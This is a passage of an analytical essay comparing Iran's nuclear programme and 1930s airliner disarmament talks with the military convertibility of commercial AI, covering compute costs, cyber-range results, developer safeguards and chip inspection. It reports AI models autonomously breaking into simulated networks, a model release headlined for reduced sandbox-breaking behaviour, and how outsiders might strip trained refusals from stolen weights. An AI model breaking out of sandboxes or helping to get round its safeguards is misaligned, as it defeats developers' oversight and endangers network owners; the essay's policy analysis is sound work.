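### Iran: from hidden plants to war

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran had another enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it only days before. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which would have needed decades to enrich a year's fuel for one large reactor but could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb much sooner. Its small size was therefore evidence about its purpose that a large commercial plant would not have provided.

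The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and that some work had continued afterwards. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had not declared. In May 2025 the agency linked several of these sites to a secret programme that had lasted until the early 2000s. The agency was not satisfied with Iran's explanations and could not establish where all the material had gone. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2025 that the inspectors had no proof of a current, systematic effort to build a weapon.

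The 2015 agreement between Iran and six major powers limited enrichment to 3.67% and the stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. Iran also agreed to stop enriching at Fordow for 15 years and to run only about 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it started enriching to 60%. It said the material was for medical isotopes, but few countries without nuclear weapons have any use for so much of it. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

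In March 2025 American intelligence chiefs told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran's targets in this war included commercial data centres. The heaviest fighting ended in April.

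The strikes damaged the plants and left outsiders knowing much less about them. Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In November 2026 they had access only to the Bushehr power station and could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium and another 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels were. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the attacks began. They still did not know exactly where it was. Libnanews also stresses that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

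In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Iran refuses to readmit inspectors to those sites until the war permanently ends and the United States meets its conditions. It accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks, and both rounds did follow critical IAEA findings. Vaynman and Volpe argued that states accept nuclear inspections because inspectors learn little of military value, but a government that expects an air raid may disagree.

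### What accounts for the reaction

| | Secrecy | Evidence of weapons work | Nuclear-armed ally | Inspection | Earlier hostility | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | Little | Official studies of the option | United States | Full | Invaded China and ruled Korea before 1945 | Chinese protests |
| **South Korea** | Weapons programme in the 1970s, unreported experiments to 2000 | Yes, mostly in the 1970s | United States | Full, though it missed the experiments | War with North Korea, 1950–53 | Pressure from its own ally |
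| **Brazil and Argentina** | Both enriched in secret | Brazilian test shaft | None in practice | Partial until the 1990s | Rivalry, but no war since the 1850s | Visits, then mutual inspection |
| **Iran** | Natanz and Fordow | Organised programme until 2003 | None | Heavy, until June 2025 | Israel and the United States, since 1979 | Sanctions, sabotage, strikes, war |

Secrecy made Iran's denials harder to believe, but four of these five countries hid something important and only Iran was attacked. Evidence of weapons work distinguishes Iran better, because its effort was larger and better organised than Brazil's. However, that work explains the timing of the strikes poorly, because most of it had ended by 2003, 22 years earlier.

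Inspections did not protect Iran from attack, nor did they protect Iraq in 1981, when Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor even though it was under IAEA safeguards. Inspections can reassure a neighbour that is willing to trust the findings, but a determined enemy can dismiss favourable reports as incomplete and use unfavourable ones as a reason to act.

Earlier hostility explains more of the opposition to Iran's nuclear programme than the programme's capabilities do. Under the Shah, an American ally, Iran planned about 20 power reactors and bought a share in a European enrichment plant. President Ford's administration was willing to sell it reactors and to consider letting it reprocess their fuel. American officials worried about what the Shah might do later and asked for controls, but nobody proposed bombing Iran. After the 1979 revolution, Washington tried to stop foreign companies from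 helping with a programme that was then much smaller. Relations soured before Iran built its enrichment plant at Natanz or enriched uranium to 60%, and before almost all the weapons work for which there is evidence.

China has as much historical reason to distrust a neighbour as almost any country, so if hostility were the only factor, Japan would have had more trouble than it has. Its alliance with the United States helps explain the difference. American protection makes attacking Japan extremely dangerous and gives Japan less reason to build a bomb, and the need for American consent gives Washington some control over Japan's plants. Iran had no such ally, which made it less dangerous to attack and gave it more reason to want a bomb. Its substitutes for an ally were also failing. Between the autumn of 2024 and the spring of 2025, Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that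 Iran supported, and destroyed much of Iran's air defence. Under the earlier model, an attacker could now expect to lose far less by striking Iran.

Brazil and Argentina are better evidence than Japan that states can tolerate a neighbour's enrichment or plutonium. Someone who thinks capability is what counts could object that China may regard Japan's plutonium as a grave threat and hold back only because of the American army. Neither Brazil nor Argentina had a nuclear-armed protector, yet each tolerated the other's enrichment. The neighbours of Germany and the Netherlands also tolerate the large commercial enrichment plants in those countries.

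Capability alone did not lead to an attack in any of these cases, but it did affect the timing of Israel's attack on Iran, which came after Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium had grown large. The best explanation is that hostility determines whether a government sees the plants as a threat, and the likely consequences of acting, which depend largely on alliances, determine how it responds. Four cases are too few to separate these factors cleanly, especially as nearly every factor made an attack on Iran more likely.

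### Airliners and bombers at Geneva

Aviation was much more widespread commercially than uranium enrichment, and in the 1920s many people in Britain feared that a rival could turn its airliners into bombers within days or even hours. The historian Brett Holman describes this fear on his blog, Airminded (2006). Airliners and bombers were both large aircraft that carried heavy loads over long distances, and many early airliners were war-surplus bombers. In 1922 P.R.C. Groves, a retired British air officer, argued that an aircraft could carry the same weight in bombs as in passengers.

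Groves was mainly thinking of Germany. The Treaty of Versailles banned it from having military aircraft, but its civil industry was booming, and in 1928 German airliners flew more than three times as many miles as British ones. Most people believed there was no defence against bombers, so a country that had scrapped its own air force might be at the mercy of a neighbour with a large airline.

At the League of Nations disarmament conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, delegates resolved in July to abolish bombing from the air, subject to agreement on measures to enforce the ban. *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (Madariaga, 1932) lists these measures, including limits on military aircraft, regulation and full publicity for civil aircraft, and an international regime for any civil aircraft that exceeded the limits.

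France had already proposed such a regime, set out in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). The premise was that arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. Countries would keep only small civil aircraft. International unions, including a single one for all of Europe, would own the larger ones, and international companies would fly the routes with pilots from all the member states. The unions would divide orders for new aircraft among national industries. The League could requisition the whole fleet, and member states would promise never to do so. France argued that this would remove the military danger without slowing technical progress, and would save money on duplicated routes. Its delegates admitted that weight alone might not identify aircraft with military uses, and suggested that engine power might have to count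 too.

Philip Noel Baker, a British scholar and peace campaigner, went further and wanted an international air force, with detachments at airfields across Europe to watch for airliners being converted to military use. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) shows that the idea had supporters in every major British party. Critics asked who would command such a force, and whether the League of Nations would have to become a world government first.

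Britain's Anthony Eden told the conference in February 1933 that military aircraft could not be banned without international control of civil aviation. The American delegate replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable, according to *Regulation of Aviation* (Taranaki Daily News, 1933). In April the United States, Canada, Argentina and Japan declared international control unacceptable outside Europe. The Foreign Secretary, John Simon, confirmed this to Parliament (Hansard, 1934). He knew of no other government that opposed the principle outright, but there was no general agreement on it because nobody had produced a workable scheme.

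The British government also had objections it did not state publicly. Scovill's *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934* found that air force leaders feared a ban on military aircraft would strengthen countries with bigger airlines than Britain's. They also thought France would have too much influence over an international airline. Britain wanted to keep bombers for policing remote parts of its empire too, an exception that angered other delegates in May 1933.

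Each objection made the others harder to meet, because governments would not give up bombers while their neighbours had airliners, or hand their airlines to a body that a rival might dominate. The commission on aviation met for the last time on 17 March 1933, according to Hansard (1936), and Germany left the conference that October. Scovill also blames the conference's failure on the Depression and the fighting between Japan and China. A better plan for airliners would probably not have saved it.

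When war came, hardly anyone used converted airliners as bombers. Holman thinks the main reason was commercial. Airlines wanted aircraft that were cheap to run, while air forces wanted ones that could get in and out quickly, and by the late 1930s most airliners were too slow to survive against fighters. The German air force did use Junkers 52 transports as bombers in Spain and Poland, but it had not taken them from airlines. Vaynman and Volpe class civilian and military aircraft as easy to distinguish, which was much truer in 1939 than in 1932. The delegates had reason to worry, since the two types were similar then and nobody could be sure they would diverge.

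AI resembles aviation more than uranium in how widely businesses use it and how little they would welcome foreign control. Whether AI follows the same course as aviation depends on whether companies and armies want different things from a model. Airline passengers did not care whether their plane could escape a fighter, but a bank and a general staff might both want the model that reasons best. Inspectors could also measure an airliner in person, which they cannot do with a model's weights.

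German civil aviation helped create the German air force, mostly through its people and factories. Officially civilian flying schools trained military pilots, and Erhard Milch, who had run the airline Lufthansa, became the second most senior official in the new air ministry in 1933. Limits on the size of airliners would have done nothing to prevent this, though the French clauses on mixed crews and shared orders might have helped a little.

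## Technical evidence: what turning commercial AI to military use takes

Airliners made poor bombers because airlines and air forces came to want different aircraft. A commercial AI model may suit an army better than airliners suited air forces, but fitting it to military tasks still takes time, money and further work, which together make up its conversion cost. Military use requires adapting, connecting and testing the model, and Hickey adds integrating it with systems the forces already own. There is no formula for conversion cost like the one engineers have for separative work in uranium enrichment, but developers and testers have published enough figures for rough estimates. These vary enormously between military uses.

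### Compute for adapting a model

Suppose a company trained a commercial model with $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or individual calculations, and a government wants to adapt it by training it further on military data. Assume that the extra training takes 1% as much computing as the original run. The government has 100,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume they reach 40% of their top speed. The adaptation then takes

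$$t = \frac{0.01 \times 5\times10^{26}}{10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 125{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about a day and a half.

The number of chips is realistic, since the Stargate site at Abilene has about that many, and they are faster than the type assumed here. The 1% figure is much less certain, because light adaptation on a small set of examples can take far less, while long training by trial and error can take far more.

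| Extra training, as a share of the original run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14 days | 1.4 days | 3.5 hours |
| 1% | 5 months | 14 days | 1.4 days |
| 10% | 4 years | 5 months | 14 days |
| 100% (a new model) | 40 years | 4 years | 5 months |

A government with a tenth of Abilene's chips could still adapt a model in two weeks. The cost would also be modest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with current chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Abilene's chips drew a little over 200 megawatts, so the day and a half they would need for the same work would be worth about $20 million.

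Measured by computing alone, the commercial model in this example is 99% of the way to the military one, compared with 69% for reactor fuel on its way to weapons grade. That comparison is misleading, however. Separative work really is most of the labour of making weapons-grade uranium, whereas computing is probably a small part of a military AI project. The calculation leaves out at least three other parts:

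- **Secure networks.** Armed forces cannot normally put secret data in an ordinary commercial data centre. Either the model has to move to an approved network, or officials have to approve the data centre.
- **Data.** A company that trained its model on the public internet has few sonar recordings or intercepted messages. The forces may have them, but someone has to collect, label and clear them for use.
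- **Testing.** Officers need to know how often the model fails at the military task, which its scores on civilian tests do not tell them.

One case suggests that a commercial model can reach a government network within weeks of its release. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the developer Anthropic had released a new model. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) announced that approved American government security teams could use it on GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for government customers. GovCloud handles sensitive but unclassified work, and the announcement concerned cyber defence, so moving a model to a secret network would probably take longer.

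### Compute for running it

After adapting a model, a government has to keep paying to run it. In hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to succeed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that rate, about $11 an hour, running 100,000 copies around the clock would cost about $26 million a day, more than the entire adaptation in the example above. A state's usable strength may therefore depend mostly on how many copies it can run and for how long. More computing also improves each copy's answers to hard problems.

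Pruet and colleagues proposed two measures of this capacity in their paper for OpenAI. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose until that capacity is online. They reasoned that a country with a lot of scattered computing might get little help from it in a crisis against an adversary that had tied computing more closely to its armed forces and intelligence services. They suggested that tracking both measures would be useful, but gave no figures for any country.

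A hypothetical example shows why the second measure could matter. Country A has 10 million chips and can convert 20% of them to military use after 60 days. Country B has 3 million and can convert 40% after 10 days. By day 90 of a crisis, A has had 2 million chips in military use for 30 days, or 60 million chip-days, while B has had 1.2 million for 80 days, or 96 million. A catches up on day 135, so its larger civilian industry gives it an advantage only in a longer crisis.

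Compute Mobilization Latency resembles breakout time, but a rival would find it much harder to calculate because it depends on contracts, emergency laws, security approvals, and how many paying customers a government is willing to cut off. A government can shorten it by signing agreements in advance, which adds no chips that a satellite could see.

Some military computing cannot come from commercial data centres. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that ships, aircraft and forward bases must often run models on their own hardware because the enemy may jam their communications. This requires different chips, lower power use and further engineering. Dotterrer says that within about twelve months, ordinary consumer hardware can run models with the capabilities of today's frontier models. If the same holds for field equipment,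 a unit cut off from the cloud would use a model about a year behind the best.

### Hacking with the commercial model

In cyber operations, the civilian and military versions of a model can have the same weights but different usage restrictions, meaning the refusals, filters and contract terms a developer uses to limit what customers do.

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. A month later, a newer version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI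 tests*). With so few attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range's builders left no deliberate way in. The models started with network access but no login, and had to steal the administrator's password data for the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be very high for an attack without human help. The fastest run took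 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

The test was easier than a real operation in several ways. No human defenders were watching, the builders had switched off one of Windows' main protections for passwords, and the network was small and had no real users. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems earlier than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not show "that a model could evade a capable security operations team", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. AISI expects the models' real abilities to be higher than its results, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'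 UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both could be right, since a better-equipped model might do more in the same test and still fail against alert defenders.

AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, and nobody had to retrain them for the tests. The results are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do. They are still a good guide to how much work it takes to convert the models to military use, because a government working with the developer could have the same version.

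OpenAI had already drawn a similar conclusion from its own tests. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and took control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI graded its own model, but AISI said after the Zero Energy tests that its results supported the rating for both Astra models.

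OpenAI released Astra two days later, with its most advanced hacking abilities open only to a small group of testers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate software screens what users ask and what the model does. This software is not part of the weights, so a thief who copied them would have only the trained refusals to remove. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company encrypts saved copies of the model and isolates the systems on which it develops them.

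Anthropic gives the two versions different names. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on the same day as OpenAI's designation, as two configurations of a single model. Fable, for general use, has more safeguards on biology and cybersecurity than Mythos. The company had done the same in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable passed risky requests to a weaker model, and that Anthropic would work with the US government to deploy Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. With version 5.2, organisations could apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

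Outsiders have less evidence about Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 than about Astra. AISI reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left it out (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI did test the model behind version 5.2.

The difficulty of conversion therefore depends on who is doing it. The developer, or a government that it gives access to, can get the unrestricted model with almost no effort. An outsider has to get around the restricted version's safeguards, steal the weights or wait for someone to publish a comparable model. A rival assessing the threat would have to assume that access is easy, at least if it believes that the developer's government can get what it asks for. Even with the unrestricted model, attackers still need a way into the right network, intelligence about what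 it controls, and a plan for what to do there without the defenders noticing.

### Planning and intelligence

Staff officers write reports, compare options and schedule deliveries, and companies pay for models that do the same. Hickey suggests that a customer support model could also analyse intelligence, and that a commercial logistics model could also manage military supplies. In 2024 he noted that two commercial products, Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP, were already being tested for battlefield assessment and planning. Converting a model for this work mostly means connecting it to maps, unit records, message systems and secret databases, each with its own access rules.

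Military planning is harder to judge than hacking, where a model on a cyber range either recovers the password data or doesn't. Pruet and colleagues observe that AI has advanced fastest where right and wrong are clear, as in mathematics. War plans have no clearly correct answer, and an army can usually test them only in exercises whose rules are guesses. Success at commercial planning is weak evidence of how well a model would plan against an opponent who is trying to deceive it.

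Pruet and colleagues also give a reason to think that a modest increase in computing could produce a large jump in what a commander can do. They define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a system can reliably judge the consequences. Suppose a supply route looks attractive for five moves and becomes a disaster on the sixth. A side that can see only four moves ahead takes the route, while a side that can see six can use it as a trap. Extra computing could therefore make a sudden difference if it lengthens the horizon past the depth of a common trap. The argument is theoretical, and Pruet and colleagues do not test it on real military planning.

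The US Department of Defense has told its staff to integrate commercial models within thirty days of public release, according to Dotterrer. This is a target for making a model available, which takes less time than teaching a headquarters to rely on it. Still, most of the integration work is building the connections to the model, so a military that has done this once can switch to a second model with much less work.

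### Weapons need sensors, factories and trials

A model that guides a drone or picks out a target has to run on a small computer that can survive heat and shocks, and it has to work with cameras, radars and radios. A factory then has to build the aircraft or missile. A data centre can help engineers with the design, but it contributes nothing directly to these steps.

Testing alone can take longer than every other step so far. If a weapon fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, a tester who has seen no failures needs

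$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure. On a cyber range, 299 runs at $168 each would cost about $50,000, and they could all run at once. Live missile firings, at one a day, would take ten months and use up 299 missiles. Simulation can replace some of them, but engineers have to check the simulation against real firings. Whenever the armed forces change the model, they also have to repeat at least some of the trials. If developers release better models every few months, the armed forces have to choose between a tested older model and an untested newer one.

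Commercial AI may affect weapons more by speeding up research than by guiding them. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The American submarines now on order could then be obsolete before the last of them goes to sea. They think private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country, so governments would gain a research tool built on a scale comparable to their own defence laboratories. But they also say very few studies have measured AI's effect on science, and in February 2026 they thought no sound projection was possible. Even a much better sensor would still have to be manufactured and tested at sea.

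### What the people can be made to do

How well the skills behind frontier AI transfer depends on the military use. Someone who builds secure software for a bank already knows most of what a military hacking unit needs. An engineer who trains language models can adapt one to intelligence reports, but has to learn what analysts do and why they distrust certain sources. The same engineer knows little about warheads or aircraft, so the skills transfer poorly there.

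Dotterrer argues that the scarce people are those who do the "last mile" of adapting a model that anyone can get to a particular military problem. Research ideas spread within months through published papers, but this work depends on unwritten knowledge of a specific organisation. He was in the first group of the US Army's AI Scholars, experienced officers whom the army sends to graduate school and then to technical posts. The programme takes about four years, which is a rough estimate of how long an army needs to train such people itself. Its officers have had worse promotion results than the army as a whole because they return too late for the command posts that the promotion system rewards.

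An army can save those four years by hiring such engineers, but technology companies pay them six- and seven-figure salaries. Contracting with a company for their work is probably the fastest route, and the company then decides who does what.

States differ in how far they can order civilians to help. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. American employees can resign, and in 2018 Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its staff protested. A government could go further in a war, as many did with physicists in the 1940s. But it can force people to work more easily than it can get good ideas from them, and foreign researchers may go home. According to the think-tank MacroPolo, whose figures Dotterrer cites, American institutions employed 59% of top AI researchers in 2019 and 42%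 in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. These figures don't measure researchers' willingness to work on weapons.

Talent is the least reliable of the three assets in an emergency. A government can take over a data centre or copy a model's weights in a day, but it needs some cooperation from the staff to keep improving the model.

### How the comparison with enrichment comes out

The AI entries in the table below are rough judgments based on the evidence above, made assuming that the developer cooperates with the government.

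| | Reactor-grade uranium | Hacking | Planning and intelligence | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to convert** | Days to weeks for the material, then a month to a year for a bomb | Hours to days for the model, longer for an operation | Weeks to install, months or years to rely on it | Years |
| **Visibility of the last step** | Inspectors can measure it | Almost none before an attack | Very little | Trials and deployment often show |
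| **Threshold** | About 90% enrichment, and a known quantity | Only developers' own definitions | None | None for the model, though the weapon has known limits |
| **Ageing and spread** | The material keeps indefinitely and spreads slowly | Months | Months for the model, years for the connections | The weapon lasts, but its model falls behind |

Hacking is the use in which AI most resembles a technology with a short breakout time, and in some ways it goes further. Reactor fuel needs more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, but Astra had already crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold when the company put it on sale. Its situation is closer to that of research reactors that run on highly enriched uranium, where guards and inspectors, more than any remaining enrichment work, keep the material from being made into a bomb. For an AI model, the developer runs the equivalent safeguards.

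A rival also cannot see the last step in turning a commercial model to hacking. Inspectors who found uranium enriched to 60% would know that its owner had moved closer to a weapon, but if Anthropic let an intelligence agency use Mythos, outsiders could measure no change. Weapons are much easier to monitor, for the same reasons that Hickey suggested looking for the missile.

Fear is harder to limit without a threshold. Neighbours of a state that enriches uranium can agree that enrichment to 5% is tolerable and enrichment to 60% is not. OpenAI's two conditions use the words "many" and "hardened", and another developer could draw the line elsewhere. AISI's ranges are closer to a common scale because different companies' models can attempt the same network, but keeping the ranges difficult is hard. The institute's head had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

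AI differs most clearly from enriched uranium in how quickly it ages, and this makes it less frightening. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a stock enriched in one decade is just as useful in the next. A model's weights don't decay, but rival models overtake them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that operators replace AI chips and servers every three to six years and that AI capabilities cannot be stockpiled.

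Rivals can also download similar weights that other developers have published. Dotterrer estimates that these open-weight models are three months behind the best closed ones. He also says that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. On the assumptions of the first example, training the model from scratch on 100,000 chips takes 145 days. At that rate of improvement, it would take 48 days a year later and 16 days the year after.

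In hacking, open-weight models probably lag the frontier by more than three months. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, AISI thinks they may reach comparable cyber capability in 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so the lag would be between four and sixteen months. Having the weights is also not enough to run 100,000 copies of a model.

In the bargaining model of preventive attack, a short lag lowers $w$, the weight of the period in which the leader is ahead, and so weakens the case for attacking. This holds only if the leader cannot turn a brief advantage into a lasting one, for example by using AI to pull further ahead in AI research, or by planting software in its rival's networks while it can. The short lag also means that a state that refrains from building frontier models gives its neighbours little security, because they still have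 to worry about everyone who can download one.

### Whether adoption matters more than possession

Some scholars would say this attention to models is misplaced. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than from inventing it first. In his account, America overtook Britain around 1900 because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine tools widely, even though Germany led in the new science of chemistry.

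Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to armed forces in a 2023 article on electricity. Hickey, citing the article, notes that electrification made warships faster and harder to detect and improved their communications. But Ding and Dafoe found that such effects arrive late, come through many small uses, and depend heavily on gains in the wider economy. Michael Horowitz had argued in 2010 that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. If these arguments are right, a country could have the world's best commercial models for years before its army fought any better. Danzig makes the same point with his image of a feast in front of a wired jaw, and Pruet and colleagues found that the security officials they interviewed often called adoption the decisive factor.

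The evidence on talent and integration supports them. The US Army has access to leading models but struggles to keep the officers who can apply them. Dotterrer thinks China may have the advantage here despite its inferior models, because its institutions aim to move commercial technology quickly into military service.

On this argument, as on Hickey's, a rival could wait for signs of military use. But Ding and Dafoe also think that a strong civilian industry in the technology eventually gives a country's forces an advantage. On their view, commercial AI is still latent military capability, but of the slow, general kind that Mearsheimer calls latent power. Neighbouring countries would have decades to adjust, as they did with electricity.

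Whether they would have decades depends on how similar AI is to electricity. Navies had to rebuild their ships to electrify them, whereas an army that has connected one model to its systems can replace it with a better one in weeks. In 2026 the best models went from hacking a weakly defended test range to hacking a hardened one in about seven months. But better models have not yet removed the need for trials, trained officers and commanders who trust the results, which have always been the slow parts of adopting new technology.

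The adoption argument is weakest for hacking. An intelligence agency that already breaks into foreign networks needs no new doctrine to use a better tool, and a few hundred specialists could do the work. The agency may have the unrestricted model long before most of the army has learned to use the ordinary version.

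## Technical evidence: whether inspection could show that compute is civilian

A rival cannot see from outside what a data centre is computing, just as it cannot see what a centrifuge hall is making. But Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium on a commercial scale without alarming their neighbours, partly because inspectors go inside the plants. Researchers have proposed several ways of doing something similar for AI, and in 2026 they began to test some of them.

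### How inspection makes enrichment tolerable

A state under nuclear safeguards declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each plant and period they work out the material unaccounted for:

$$\text{MUF} = B + R - S - E$$

The material unaccounted for is $B + R - S - E$, where $B$ is the stock at the start, $R$ is what the plant received, $S$ is what it shipped out, and $E$ is the stock that inspectors measure at the end. The result should be zero, but every measurement has some error, and at a large plant a small percentage is a lot of material. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% at plants that reprocess spent fuel. At Rokkasho's planned output of 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

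Accounting alone can't rule out theft, so inspectors add other checks. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container between visits. Swabs pick up particles that reveal how far an operator has enriched uranium. The IAEA also installs cameras in housings that show signs of tampering, and a newer system adds laser scanners that detect movement around stored items (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

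The aim is timely warning. Inspectors try to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of material within a month if it is plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, and within a year if it is reactor-grade uranium. A warning is useful only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{convert}},$$

meaning that others can find out and act before the state finishes converting the material. Iran's 60% uranium needed so little further work that even daily visits left other governments only days to respond.

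Inspectors can also miss whatever a state does not declare. In the 1980s they visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, a failure Avellar and Grunewald attribute partly to the IAEA's focus on individual plants. The agency has since drawn on a wider range of information about each country. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits its methods with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment, but this overstates the agency's role, since an exile group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

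The IAEA also depends on states' consent to inspections. In the 1990s its inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium accounts, and North Korea eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed plants since 2025. The agency can report such states to the Security Council but can't force them to admit inspectors.

### What an AI inspector would count

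Advanced chips are the best candidate for inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips, like nuclear material, are expensive, countable and made by few suppliers. Baker and colleagues note that chips are fairly specialised and sit in large buildings, whereas data and algorithms take up almost no space, and engineers, electricity and water have many other uses.

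Baker and colleagues adapt the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. An inspector would have to check that a country's declared computing was what the country claimed, and that the country had no undeclared computing. They limit the task to "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

Even good accounts could miss a dangerous amount of hidden compute. An error of 1% in the world total would be about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate conversion, that many chips could train a frontier model from scratch in a little over three months, or adapt an existing one in about a day. The 80-kilogram uncertainty in Rokkasho's plutonium accounts poses much the same problem.

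### Following the chips

Inspectors could start with the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If inspectors knew where these machines were, how many hours they ran and how many chips came from each silicon wafer, they could estimate the output, much as nuclear inspectors estimate enrichment capacity by counting centrifuges. The estimate would miss some chips, because Chinese manufacturers have also made AI chips with older lithography machines.

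Documents can track chips after they leave the factory but are easy to forge. Inspection visits are better, though not foolproof. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server company Super Micro smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

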